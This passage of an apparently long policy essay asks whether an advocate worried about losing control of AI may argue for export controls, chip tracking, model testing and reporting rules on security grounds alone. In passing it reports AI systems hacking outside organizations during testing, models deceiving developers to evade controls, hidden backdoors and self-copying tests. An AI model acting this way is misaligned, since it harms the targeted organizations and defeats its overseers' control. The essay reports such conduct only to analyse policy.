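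It does matter whether each party has reason to think the others know. Suppose the senator has read a report by the advocate's group and understands what she fears, but she thinks he hasn't read it. Her silence doesn't mislead him, but she can't say they chose to set the subject aside, because she believed she was keeping it from him. If he had mentioned the report at the start of the meeting, she could have talked only about theft and had a much better claim to be doing what Sunstein describes.

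An advocate can often meet the condition easily. She might say, "My group mostly works on the risk of losing control of AI, but today I want to talk about theft." Sometimes an organization's name is enough. The organizations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Pause AI. A reader who sees those names together will not assume that they all support it for the same reason. A small policy group with a neutral name gives listeners no such clue. Explaining its fears on its website is better than hiding them, since the senator's staff can find them there, but the advocate still has no reason to assume that anyone has looked.

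The advocate can't use Sunstein's idea to defend her silence, because she can't say that she and the senator have agreed to disagree. She may have some other defense, such as a general right to keep her motives private. Similarly, someone who signs a petition for a pedestrian crossing outside a school usually doesn't know why her neighbors signed, but she does nothing wrong, and she doesn't need a theory of agreement to justify her signature.

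### Whether everyone already assumes mixed motives

Many people who work in politics would find this condition naive. Senators know that their visitors have interests, employers and causes, and that visitors present the part of the case most likely to persuade. Sunstein describes legislation as the product of compromises by people "who are often self-interested" and whose values conflict. If a senator assumes that his visitors have reasons they don't mention, he already knows that an advocate's reasons may differ from his own, and the condition is satisfied before the meeting begins.

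This reply has considerable merit, because what people infer from silence depends on what they expect. A home buyer expects the seller's agent to praise the kitchen and not to mention the noisy street, so the agent's silence misleads few buyers. Similarly, a senator who hears Nvidia argue against export controls knows that the company sells chips, and he can allow for that interest even if its lobbyist doesn't mention it. If every lobbyist had to list all her motives, senators would mostly learn things they already knew.

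But to allow for someone's other motive, the senator needs to know at least roughly what it is, not just that it probably exists. He knows which way to correct for Nvidia's motive, but he may not know whether the advocate's unstated reason makes her want a stricter bill than he does, a weaker one, or one that covers different companies. He might assume that she wants funding for her group or a job in government, and guard against the wrong thing.

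Suspicious readers guess at different motives. Nvidia saw "doomers" behind limits on chip sales, while The Dossier saw commercial advantage behind Ball and Buchanan's case for mandatory audits. Their op-ed had disclosed that Buchanan was an outside adviser to Anthropic, and the commentator concluded from this, and from Ball's similar views on policy, that the piece was a "corporate memo" from the company. An advisory role and a similar position are thin evidence for that. But the disclosure gave readers a specific connection to weigh, including readers who thought the commentator had made too much of it. Without the disclosure, they would have had only the general belief that people in Washington have motives.

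How much listeners expect a speaker to disclose also depends on the speaker's role. A home buyer expects the surveyor he hired to mention damp walls, but may not expect the seller's agent to. Policy groups often present themselves more like surveyors than like sellers' agents. They offer expert briefings and help with technical drafting, and senators listen to them partly because they have no commercial stake. An advocate who benefits from that trust can't easily argue that the senator should have treated her like any other lobbyist.

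If the senator already assumes that the advocate has other reasons, and would not much care what they were, the advocate loses little by telling him. If she expects to lose his vote by telling him, she does not believe that he has already taken her real concern into account. Her reluctance to tell him is therefore some evidence that the condition the reply depends on has not been met.

It is not conclusive, because the advocate may be silent for the senator's sake. He may know what she fears and prefer that nobody raise it in front of his staff, since the president has called such fears a hoax. He might even have told her beforehand that he prefers this. In that case the two of them have set the subject aside together, much as judges do, though his colleagues and voters have not.

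## Export controls: which reasons support which rules

Many people can sign a statement without agreeing on what should follow from it. This is harder with an export control, because officials have to decide which chips, countries and buyers it covers, and supporters with different reasons for limiting China's access to chips often want different answers. Since 2022, American policy has changed direction several times as different reasons became more influential.

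### Four reasons for limiting sales

Senator Elizabeth Warren gave the military reason on December 3, 2026, when the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. She said she had not come across any American who wanted to let the Chinese military use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, argued more broadly that the United States is in a race to "control machine intelligence" and must not lose.

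Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips to autocracies would hold them back for a few years, giving democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* gives a different safety reason, that existential risk grows as more people gain the means to build powerful AI. The extra time helps only if the leading developers use it well, whereas having fewer developers might help even if none of them slowed down.

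The same blogger also wants to stop AI from helping authoritarian governments stay in power, and would count this as part of AI safety. On this view, the main danger is what a government does to its own people.

John Moolenaar defends the controls on economic as well as security grounds. In an announcement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he said that a bill against chip smuggling would "protect American jobs and industry." But while American companies that buy chips gain when fewer go abroad, those that make chips lose customers. Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad.

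Taken alone, each reason recommends roughly the following.

| Choice | Military advantage | Time for safety work | Preventing repression | Protecting domestic industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China weaker or older chips? | Only if they add little to its military power | Only if the total is too small to train dangerous models | Not to buyers who would use them for surveillance | Chipmakers say yes; American buyers say yes once their own orders are filled |
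| Supply third countries? | Yes, with checks that the chips stay there | Yes, with safety conditions on whoever runs the chips | Not to repressive governments, even friendly ones | Yes, ideally in American-owned data centers |
| Rent computing power to Chinese companies? | No | Perhaps, if the provider watches for dangerous work | Only after screening the customer | Yes |
| Trade controls for concessions? | For a larger gain in security | For an agreement on AI safety that both sides can check | For better treatment of the people at risk | For revenue, minerals or access to markets |
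| What to do with a lead? | Keep it, if necessary by going faster | Spend it on caution | No clear answer | Turn it into sales |

Everyone in the table can agree to keep the newest chips away from the Chinese military, but they agree on much less beyond that. Someone who worries about repression will care more about who buys a chip than how fast it is, because facial recognition software can run on fairly modest chips. Someone who worries about dangerous training runs will care about total computing power, because a developer can often make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this is less efficient and uses more electricity.

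The sharpest conflict is over renting computing power to Chinese companies. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests that the United States could stop selling chips to China while giving Chinese companies broad access to them over the internet, with some monitoring for dangerous workloads. Renting lets American providers cut off a customer's access to chips, which they can't do after a sale. The blogger admits that Chinese companies would probably find the arrangement condescending. A security hawk would object that it gives an adversary the computing power the controls are meant to deny.

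### Whose reason prevailed, from 2022 to 2025

According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the Biden administration began requiring licenses for certain advanced chips bound for China in 2022. When it announced the rules that October, the Commerce Department said China was using such technology for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. But the rules mostly sorted chips by performance, which suits the military reason better than the human rights one. To hinder surveillance, the department had earlier blacklisted particular companies and police agencies.

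The safety reason came closest to shaping the rules in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when the AI Diffusion Rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it also covered closed model weights, the unpublished learned numbers that make up a model. Another firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarized the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying places that accepted certain safety and security measures. An advocate who feared losing control of AI could welcome a rule that treated powerful models as hazardous in themselves. Its drafters could defend almost all of it by citing the threat from spies and hostile states, so the rule is a fair example of what such an advocate might hope to gain by offering a security reason.

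In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which Morrison Foerster says industry and American partners and allies had protested. The chipmakers' version of the industry reason had prevailed, with support from foreign governments. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explains that companies headquartered in China still needed licenses for chips in third countries, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. The administration thus kept restrictions on China while dropping those based on the technology being dangerous wherever it went. In November 2026 the bureau formally removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights.

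The next decisions concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall below the American limits. In April 2025 the administration required a license to sell it to China, which in practice stopped sales. In July it reversed this decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the reversal to a trade deal over rare earth magnets, and argued that Chinese developers should come to depend on American chips. The government's share of the revenue does not justify a sale under any of the other three reasons.

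ABC News reports that in December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping in October, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States.

### The H200 rule, clause by clause

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to export the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China. The default had been to deny them. Officials would now decide case by case if the exporter met several conditions, most of which can be traced to a particular reason.

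The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. This protects American buyers and resembles the 2025 Senate proposal to serve them first, which Nvidia opposed. The exporter must also show that the sale breaks no rule against military users and that the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm by testing that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. These clauses serve the military reason. None of the conditions covers whether the buyer will use the chips for domestic surveillance or how it will test the models it trains on them.

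The most revealing rule is the volume limit, which caps shipments of a given chip to China at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have bought 600,000, exporters could send up to 300,000 to China, a third of the combined total. The US advantage would probably be larger in practice, because American companies can also buy newer chips. But if American purchases doubled, so would the number that China could buy. The limit therefore helps preserve a US lead, as the bureau said it wanted, but does little to address concerns about how much computing power the world is putting into AI.

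The bureau justified the change by citing the need to preserve America's "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI. Members of Congress appealed to the same goal and reached the opposite conclusion. Roll Call (2026) reported that in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill requiring licenses to export certain AI chips, despite a prominent opponent in the White House. In April the committee approved the MATCH Act, which would limit China's access to the machines that make chips. The committee presented its work as a way to keep America ahead in the "AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

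Both sides of the coalition wanted America to lead, but they disagreed about whether to do that by withholding chips or by selling them, so the split was not neatly between security hawks and everyone else. Sunstein would call this agreement on a mid-level principle, and his examples suggest that such agreement will often fail to settle a particular case. An advocate who had won people over by appealing to American leadership would have found some of them supporting the H200 sales.

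### The position in December 2026

The balance shifted again in the fall of 2026, after reports that Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, might have diverted restricted chips to China. Huang testified that he had not believed this was happening. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule that followed in November as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang.

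The rule went further than stopping smuggled shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do. The January rule covered chips rated below 21,000, so about 570 chips just under that ceiling would reach the threshold. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips, so the rule covers almost any rental that would matter to them. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* recommended nearly the opposite policy.

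The industry reason also shaped the new license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, which exclude qualifying customers with headquarters in the United States if the seller reports the transaction. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials paired national security with a commitment to spread American technology around the world. An American company's data center in Malaysia serves both aims, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on what the company does there.

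Meanwhile the administration kept another control on hold. In September 2025 it had extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change that November as part of a truce in which China paused limits on rare earth exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which took effect ten days before the new rule on data centers, prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted that the tightening came as Trump was preparing for more talks with Xi. An administration that bargains with its controls has a reason to tighten some while suspending others. Supporters of the controls in the safety community would have to ask what the administration was getting in return.

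Congress then moved toward stricter limits. On the day of Huang's hearing, Scott signaled his support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On December 8 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, require businesses to track their chips, and include a softened MATCH Act. According to Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, it would also ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and direct the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access. The House had not yet voted.

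Security is again the most influential reason, largely because of one company's troubles, which safety advocates did not cause and could not have planned for. The coalition behind strict controls shrank when the president wanted a deal with Xi and grew when senators read about smuggling. The risk of losing control of AI played no visible part in either change, so someone who supports the controls because of that risk should expect little influence over how long they last.

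### Tracking chips

Location verification, which means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, has attracted unusually wide support. The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the main bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Its sponsors included Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. Supporters can want location verification for different reasons, since it could catch smugglers now and could later help countries check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI.

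In one common design for verifying a chip's location, a trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the whole exchange takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Delaying the answer would only make the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, a smuggler would have to extract the key and use it to answer from somewhere nearer the server.

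There is good evidence that smuggling is a problem worth solving. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, have ended up in China. Some of their evidence comes from trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. The figures differ because China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it first shipped them. The gap includes ordinary, unrestricted servers, but servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

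An estimate like this strengthens the military reason for tracking. It also matters to Amodei's argument, because if China has more chips than the controls allow, the United States has less time for caution than its officials may think.

Checking an international agreement would take more information than catching smugglers. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs. Each would want to know about all of the other's large clusters, including domestic ones, and what they were computing. The tracking proposals in Congress are much narrower. Huizenga's text of August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not cover a chip that an American company bought and kept in Texas. China would also learn nothing from the reports, which would go to the American government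 and the companies involved.

The bill's wording has also moved toward the smuggling purpose. The August 2025 text called for a mechanism that "permits location verification." The version that the House committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) discusses in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calls for reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Under this wording, the Commerce Department could accept periodic inspections instead of an electronic signal. That may be a sensible way to catch smugglers at less cost to manufacturers, but it could leave little technology in place for a later agreement. An advocate who supported the bill as groundwork for such an agreement would have no grounds for complaint against colleagues who had promised only to stop smuggling.

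Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, wants inspectors to arrive at random, as they do at nuclear sites, so that nobody can move the evidence first. Both purposes support random inspections, since smugglers and governments can both empty a warehouse before an announced visit. But the two purposes support different deadlines. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose its first requirements, and Rehman objects that some of the bill's deadlines are longer than the time left before very advanced AI might arrive. A senator who expects smuggling to continue for decades could reasonably accept a slower start to get a system that works.

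Manufacturers have argued mainly about whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says Nvidia's representatives told Foster they could track the chips. The company has put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the account is Foster's alone. If he is right, one of the association's most important members did not share the technical objection legislators had been weighing.

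Nvidia has also objected to building "kill switches" into its chips. Tracking does not require one, but Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which an advanced chip would need a license to operate and could not connect until someone had verified it. That would let the government control how people use chips after buying them, which is much closer to what an agreement on training runs would need. Buyers therefore have some grounds to suspect that tracking is a first step toward such control, whatever its supporters' motives. Legislators could respond by stating in the law what the tracking system may be used for, but a limit strict enough to reassure buyers might also rule out the use that safety advocates have in mind.

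### Arguing from rivalry

Suppose the advocate goes back to the senator and asks him to support the chip bills because America must beat China to the most powerful AI, and he agrees. A month later he has to consider Senator Warner's bill, which would give the government 21 days of access before release. If he believed her, he has a reason to vote against it, because a three-week delay matters in a race. Her argument therefore works against one of her own reasons for wanting the controls, which was to let American companies be careful without falling behind.

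Her supporters can reply that a control has the same effect whatever reasons people give for it. A license requirement that keeps 100,000 chips out of China would do so whether the officials who wrote it were thinking of war or of runaway AI. Scott and Warren are a fairly good example. At the same hearing, he spoke of a race that America had to win, and she said the country needs to "rein in unlimited development" of AI. They want very different things from American AI companies, but each can support the same restrictions on sales to China. Warren said that people could oppose arming the Chinese military whatever they thought about regulating AI.

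The reply is sound for a rule that leaves officials little to decide. It is weaker when they have discretion, because the reason they have accepted will guide how they use it. The H200 rule's drafters, for example, started from American leadership, which supporters of strict controls had cited for years, and even concluded that some sales should resume. Huang, too, told the senators that America must win the global competition in AI. If the advocate had argued only that China should have fewer chips because more would be dangerous, it would have been much harder to use her argument to justify selling them.

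It is less clear how much difference her words make. Scott already believes that America is in a race, and so does FDD Action (2026), a security group that supports chip tracking because it sees a "global AI arms race" with the Chinese Communist Party. An advocate who repeats the point probably adds little to the pressure for speed. But she can't rely on this defense and also claim that the argument is worth making because it wins votes. If the senator already believes it, she gains little by repeating it, and if she has to convince him, she is responsible for some of what he does as a result.

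Dropping the language of rivalry also has drawbacks. Zilan Qian argues that when Americans call the controls "AI safety", they make Chinese researchers less willing to cooperate on safety. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies that different organizations can handle the controls and the cooperation, and that some joint work on safety has succeeded while the controls were in force. The post compares this to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on reactor safety. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because the chip controls offer China no bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered countries without nuclear weapons benefits including access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

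The advocate can appeal to security without talking about a race. Warren's argument is about security, but it implies nothing about how fast American companies should go. A senator who accepts it can support the chip bills in December and mandatory testing in January without contradicting himself. If the advocate believes that the Chinese military would use the chips dangerously, she can offer this reason without undermining her own reason. She would still have to persuade the senator that American companies should use their lead to be careful, because the export rules don't require it.

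## Evaluations and compute reporting: how the accepted reason shapes the rule

The reason that wins support for a policy often determines what people build under it. Nuclear testing is an early example. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal as long as their radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders.

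Many campaigners against testing feared fallout, the radioactive dust that open-air explosions scatter over wide areas. Scientists had found one of its components, strontium-90, in milk and children's teeth, and by 1957 about half of Americans told Gallup that fallout was a real danger. Yet in the summer of 1961 a majority wanted the United States to resume testing. When President Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he said it could reduce tension with Moscow, free the world from fallout, slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and limit the arms race in a way that made Americans safer. Of these four reasons, fallout was probably the easiest to picture.

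The treaty did not serve these reasons equally well. It largely ended fallout from the countries that signed it, although France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere. It did much less to limit the arms race. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on a vigorous program of underground tests, and the United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

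Negotiators exempted underground tests mainly because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell explosions from earthquakes, not because the public feared fallout. But people who feared only fallout had little reason to object to the exemption, or to keep campaigning afterward. Those who wanted to stop the development of new weapons had won much less, though they might still have thought the bargain worth making, since a partial treaty was probably the only one on offer.

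### What the British and American institutes test

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and each dropped "safety" from its institute's name in 2025. The British institute had planned to evaluate models in four areas: abilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the systems' security, and loss of control. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, had described its subject as risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

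Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out its new tasks. The table compares the institutes' stated missions before and after the renaming.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks |
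| Added | Fraud and child sexual abuse | Rival countries' AI systems, including backdoors and foreign influence; the state of international competition; burdensome foreign regulation |
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | Individual rights, and public safety as a separate aim |
| Loss-of-control testing | Continued | Absent from the stated mission |

The institute kept working on loss of control, though British ministers did not stress it when they announced the new name. Within months its researchers had published tests of whether models could copy themselves onto other computers, and it had begun to fund outside research on alignment. This work fits a security mission fairly easily, since a model that escapes its developer's control could do many of the things a hostile hacker does. The government said the institute would not pursue research on biased algorithms, which has no such connection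 to security.

The American mission left less room for concerns about loss of control. Lutnick wanted the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did ask it to look for covert, malicious behavior, but only in systems from adversary countries. Someone who feared loss of control would worry at least as much about an American model that hid its behavior from its own developer, but the list did not include looking for one.

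Lutnick also complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security." He was accusing his predecessors of using security as a pretext, which is roughly what critics accuse the advocate of doing. Yet he kept national security as the standard for the center's work, so his accusation discredited only what he thought people had attached to the security reason.

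Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the hopeful view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability, toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The tests for cyberattacks and weapons support the first view, while the missing subjects support the second. A defender of the advocate's approach could argue that the new administration might have closed the institute if it had seen no security reason to keep it. That is plausible, but the administration kept only the part of the work that the security reason covered.

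### From hacking tests to the White House accord

The next American policy on evaluations was narrower still. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using it to create a mandatory license. Biological and chemical weapons, which Lutnick had kept on the center's list a year earlier, do not affect which models the order covers.

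The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. It also notes that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or officials defined the covered models too narrowly.

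The security reason affects who sees the results as well as what the tests measure. Publishing a detailed test of hacking ability might help attackers, so officials who worry about foreign adversaries have a fair reason to keep it secret. Someone who wants the public to be able to hold companies accountable needs it published. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it finished in August. The Commerce Department's center, which the administration has since renamed again, has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the administration had also asked the center's staff to report informally to the White House. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the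 British institute's budget.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Iris Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside check. Liu would bring in federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. This would provide an outside check without making the tests public, so a security hawk could accept it. Taylor, who set up the Commerce Department's center, goes further in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) and calls for public safety benchmarks that people can interpret.

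Events over the summer made the choice of tests look too narrow. Taylor recounts that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside organizations while the companies were testing them. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, noted that the White House completed its framework only weeks after such agents had breached companies. A test of hacking ability shows whether a model can break into a computer, but these incidents also raised the question of whether it would do so against its developer's wishes. The June order had fixed the subject of the tests before the public knew about the incidents.

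On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways". The second commitment addresses something fairly close to the advocate's own fear, even though the president, who also signed the accord, had called existential risk a hoax.

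The accord is voluntary, however. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page, deliberately light document that formalizes self-regulation, though it leaves open the possibility of future laws. The original text set no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

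- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

No date applies to the audits themselves, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined a single model.

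Loss of control therefore returned to American testing policy after AI systems had misbehaved in public, not because of arguments about foreign hackers. An advocate who had mentioned loss of control to the senator in the spring could have reminded him of that in August. If she had talked only about theft, he would have had no reason to think she had foreseen the problem.

Security officials may also come to care about control for their own reasons. Three days after the June order, Trump issued a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. Under the memorandum, the Congressional Research Service reports, systems these agencies adopt should be designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A general can want weapons that reliably follow orders without fearing human extinction. This is a better basis for the advocate's coalition than a shared interest in hacking tests,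 because the security reason and her own reason favor some of the same research.

### Whether the framing lowers safety standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think arguments of this kind have done damage. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that talk of an arms race and existential risk has let AI companies and safety groups replace the standards engineers use for dangerous technology with weaker ones.

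Khlaaf and West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr thought experts should measure risks but, in a democracy, should not decide how much risk people must accept. A society's risk tolerance is the amount of harm it is willing to live with, and a risk threshold turns this into a limit beyond which someone has to act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly what people already accept from everyday risks. Khlaaf and West stress that he did not treat the arms race then under way with the Soviet Union as a reason to relax the limit.

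No government has agreed on comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and West say that technologists have instead used their own calculation, in which falling behind China or failing to prepare for superhuman AI would be so bad that ordinary failures seem tolerable if they result from moving fast. They think this lets the people who build and promote the systems decide how many deaths are acceptable.

They also object to how the field has redefined engineering terms. A safety case traditionally presents evidence that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use, judged against a limit that someone else has already set. In Google DeepMind's safety framework, they say, the safety case helps to set that limit. The strictest standard engineering level they cite allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, whereas a company's claim that its model will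 not cause a large-scale catastrophe gives no number and does not define a catastrophe.

General tests have a similar weakness. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design against requirements for its type. Khlaaf and West think that using a model's puzzle scores to judge whether an army can select targets with it makes as little sense as certifying vehicles in general. They cite the Israeli military's use of AI to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on risk limits for AI, and armed forces to keep their existing testing methods.

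The criticism is strongest where officials use the arms race as a reason to hurry. The June memorandum that called for controllable systems was meant mainly to speed up the use of AI in national security, and it directed officials to make the most advanced models broadly available for that work. A senator who had learned to think of AI as a race might well give that instruction more weight than the safeguards.

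The argument is weaker against people who fear loss of control and want development to slow down. They are asking for a stricter limit than Khlaaf and West's opponents in industry would accept. The paper groups them with those opponents because both talk about speculative abilities, but it does not show that any agency dropped a safety test because of warnings about extinction. It mostly points out that the arguments are similar, and the companies had commercial reasons to resist strict testing anyway.

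A defender of capability tests can also say that traditional methods are incomplete. A company may release one model to millions of people who use it for purposes nobody listed in advance, so there is no single operating environment to certify it for. Testing whether such a model can help design a pathogen doesn't replace checking that it translates Arabic accurately, but it can reveal a danger that the translation test would miss. Khlaaf and West accept that engineers can usefully apply their methods to capability tests. They could describe fears about autonomous AI as speculative in 2025, but that has been harder since the break-ins of summer 2026.

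Even so, the September accord supports one of their main points. They argue that checking whether a system follows its designers' intentions is different from checking whether it is safe, because the intended use may itself cause harm. Under the accord's wording, an auditor could approve a surveillance system that identified protesters as its designers intended. The audit would be progress to someone who fears loss of control, but might not help someone worried about present harms.

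Khlaaf and West themselves give several reasons for one policy. They tell defense officials that careless use of AI will leave American forces open to attack and could help China. In the same paper, they condemn the deaths of civilians and the loss of democratic control. A reader who cares only about military advantage can accept the first argument and still see that Khlaaf and West have other aims.

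### Four reporting rules

Governments have written several rules that use computation to decide which developers must report. The rules differ in what developers must disclose and to whom, largely because lawmakers gave different reasons for them.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Content of the report | Recipient | Stated purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training plans, protection of the model from theft, results of safety tests | Federal government, through the Commerce Department | Safe and reliable AI, including for national defense and critical infrastructure | Revoked on January 20, 2025 |
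| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice that a model has met or will meet the threshold; later, serious incidents | European Commission | A single market with protection for health, safety and fundamental rights | In force, with the threshold under review |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, with the main duties on developers earning over $500 million a year | Safety framework, summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, serious incidents | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Transparency about catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
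| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, with a similar revenue test | Safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety and transparency of the most advanced models | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The 2023 order is the closest real case to the advocate's bill. President Biden based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defense, so he needed a defense reason, whatever else his officials feared. Reflecting that reason, companies had to report who held a model's weights and how well they were protected. But the order's definition of the models of concern also included those that might evade human control through deception. Its drafters had openly included the advocate's own reason in a public security measure.

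The defense reason did not protect the order. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rule it proposed in 2024. Executive orders are easy to revoke, so this is better evidence that the instrument was weak than that the reason was. Still, it shows that an advocate cannot count on a security label to keep a policy alive when a new president sees it as a burden on industry.

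California's law addresses loss of control more explicitly. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Such a report would serve no purpose in a law aimed only at foreign spies. The reports go to an emergency agency, which also fits a law about disasters, although an agency that plans for earthquakes and wildfires may need help judging what a deceptive model is likely to do next.

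Both state laws require developers to explain how they manage risk and to report incidents, but neither makes a company notify the government just for starting a large training run. The European duty to notify can apply before training ends. The advocate would care about this difference because she wants early warning of dangerous models. The incident reports are worth more to someone who wants companies to answer for harm they have already done.

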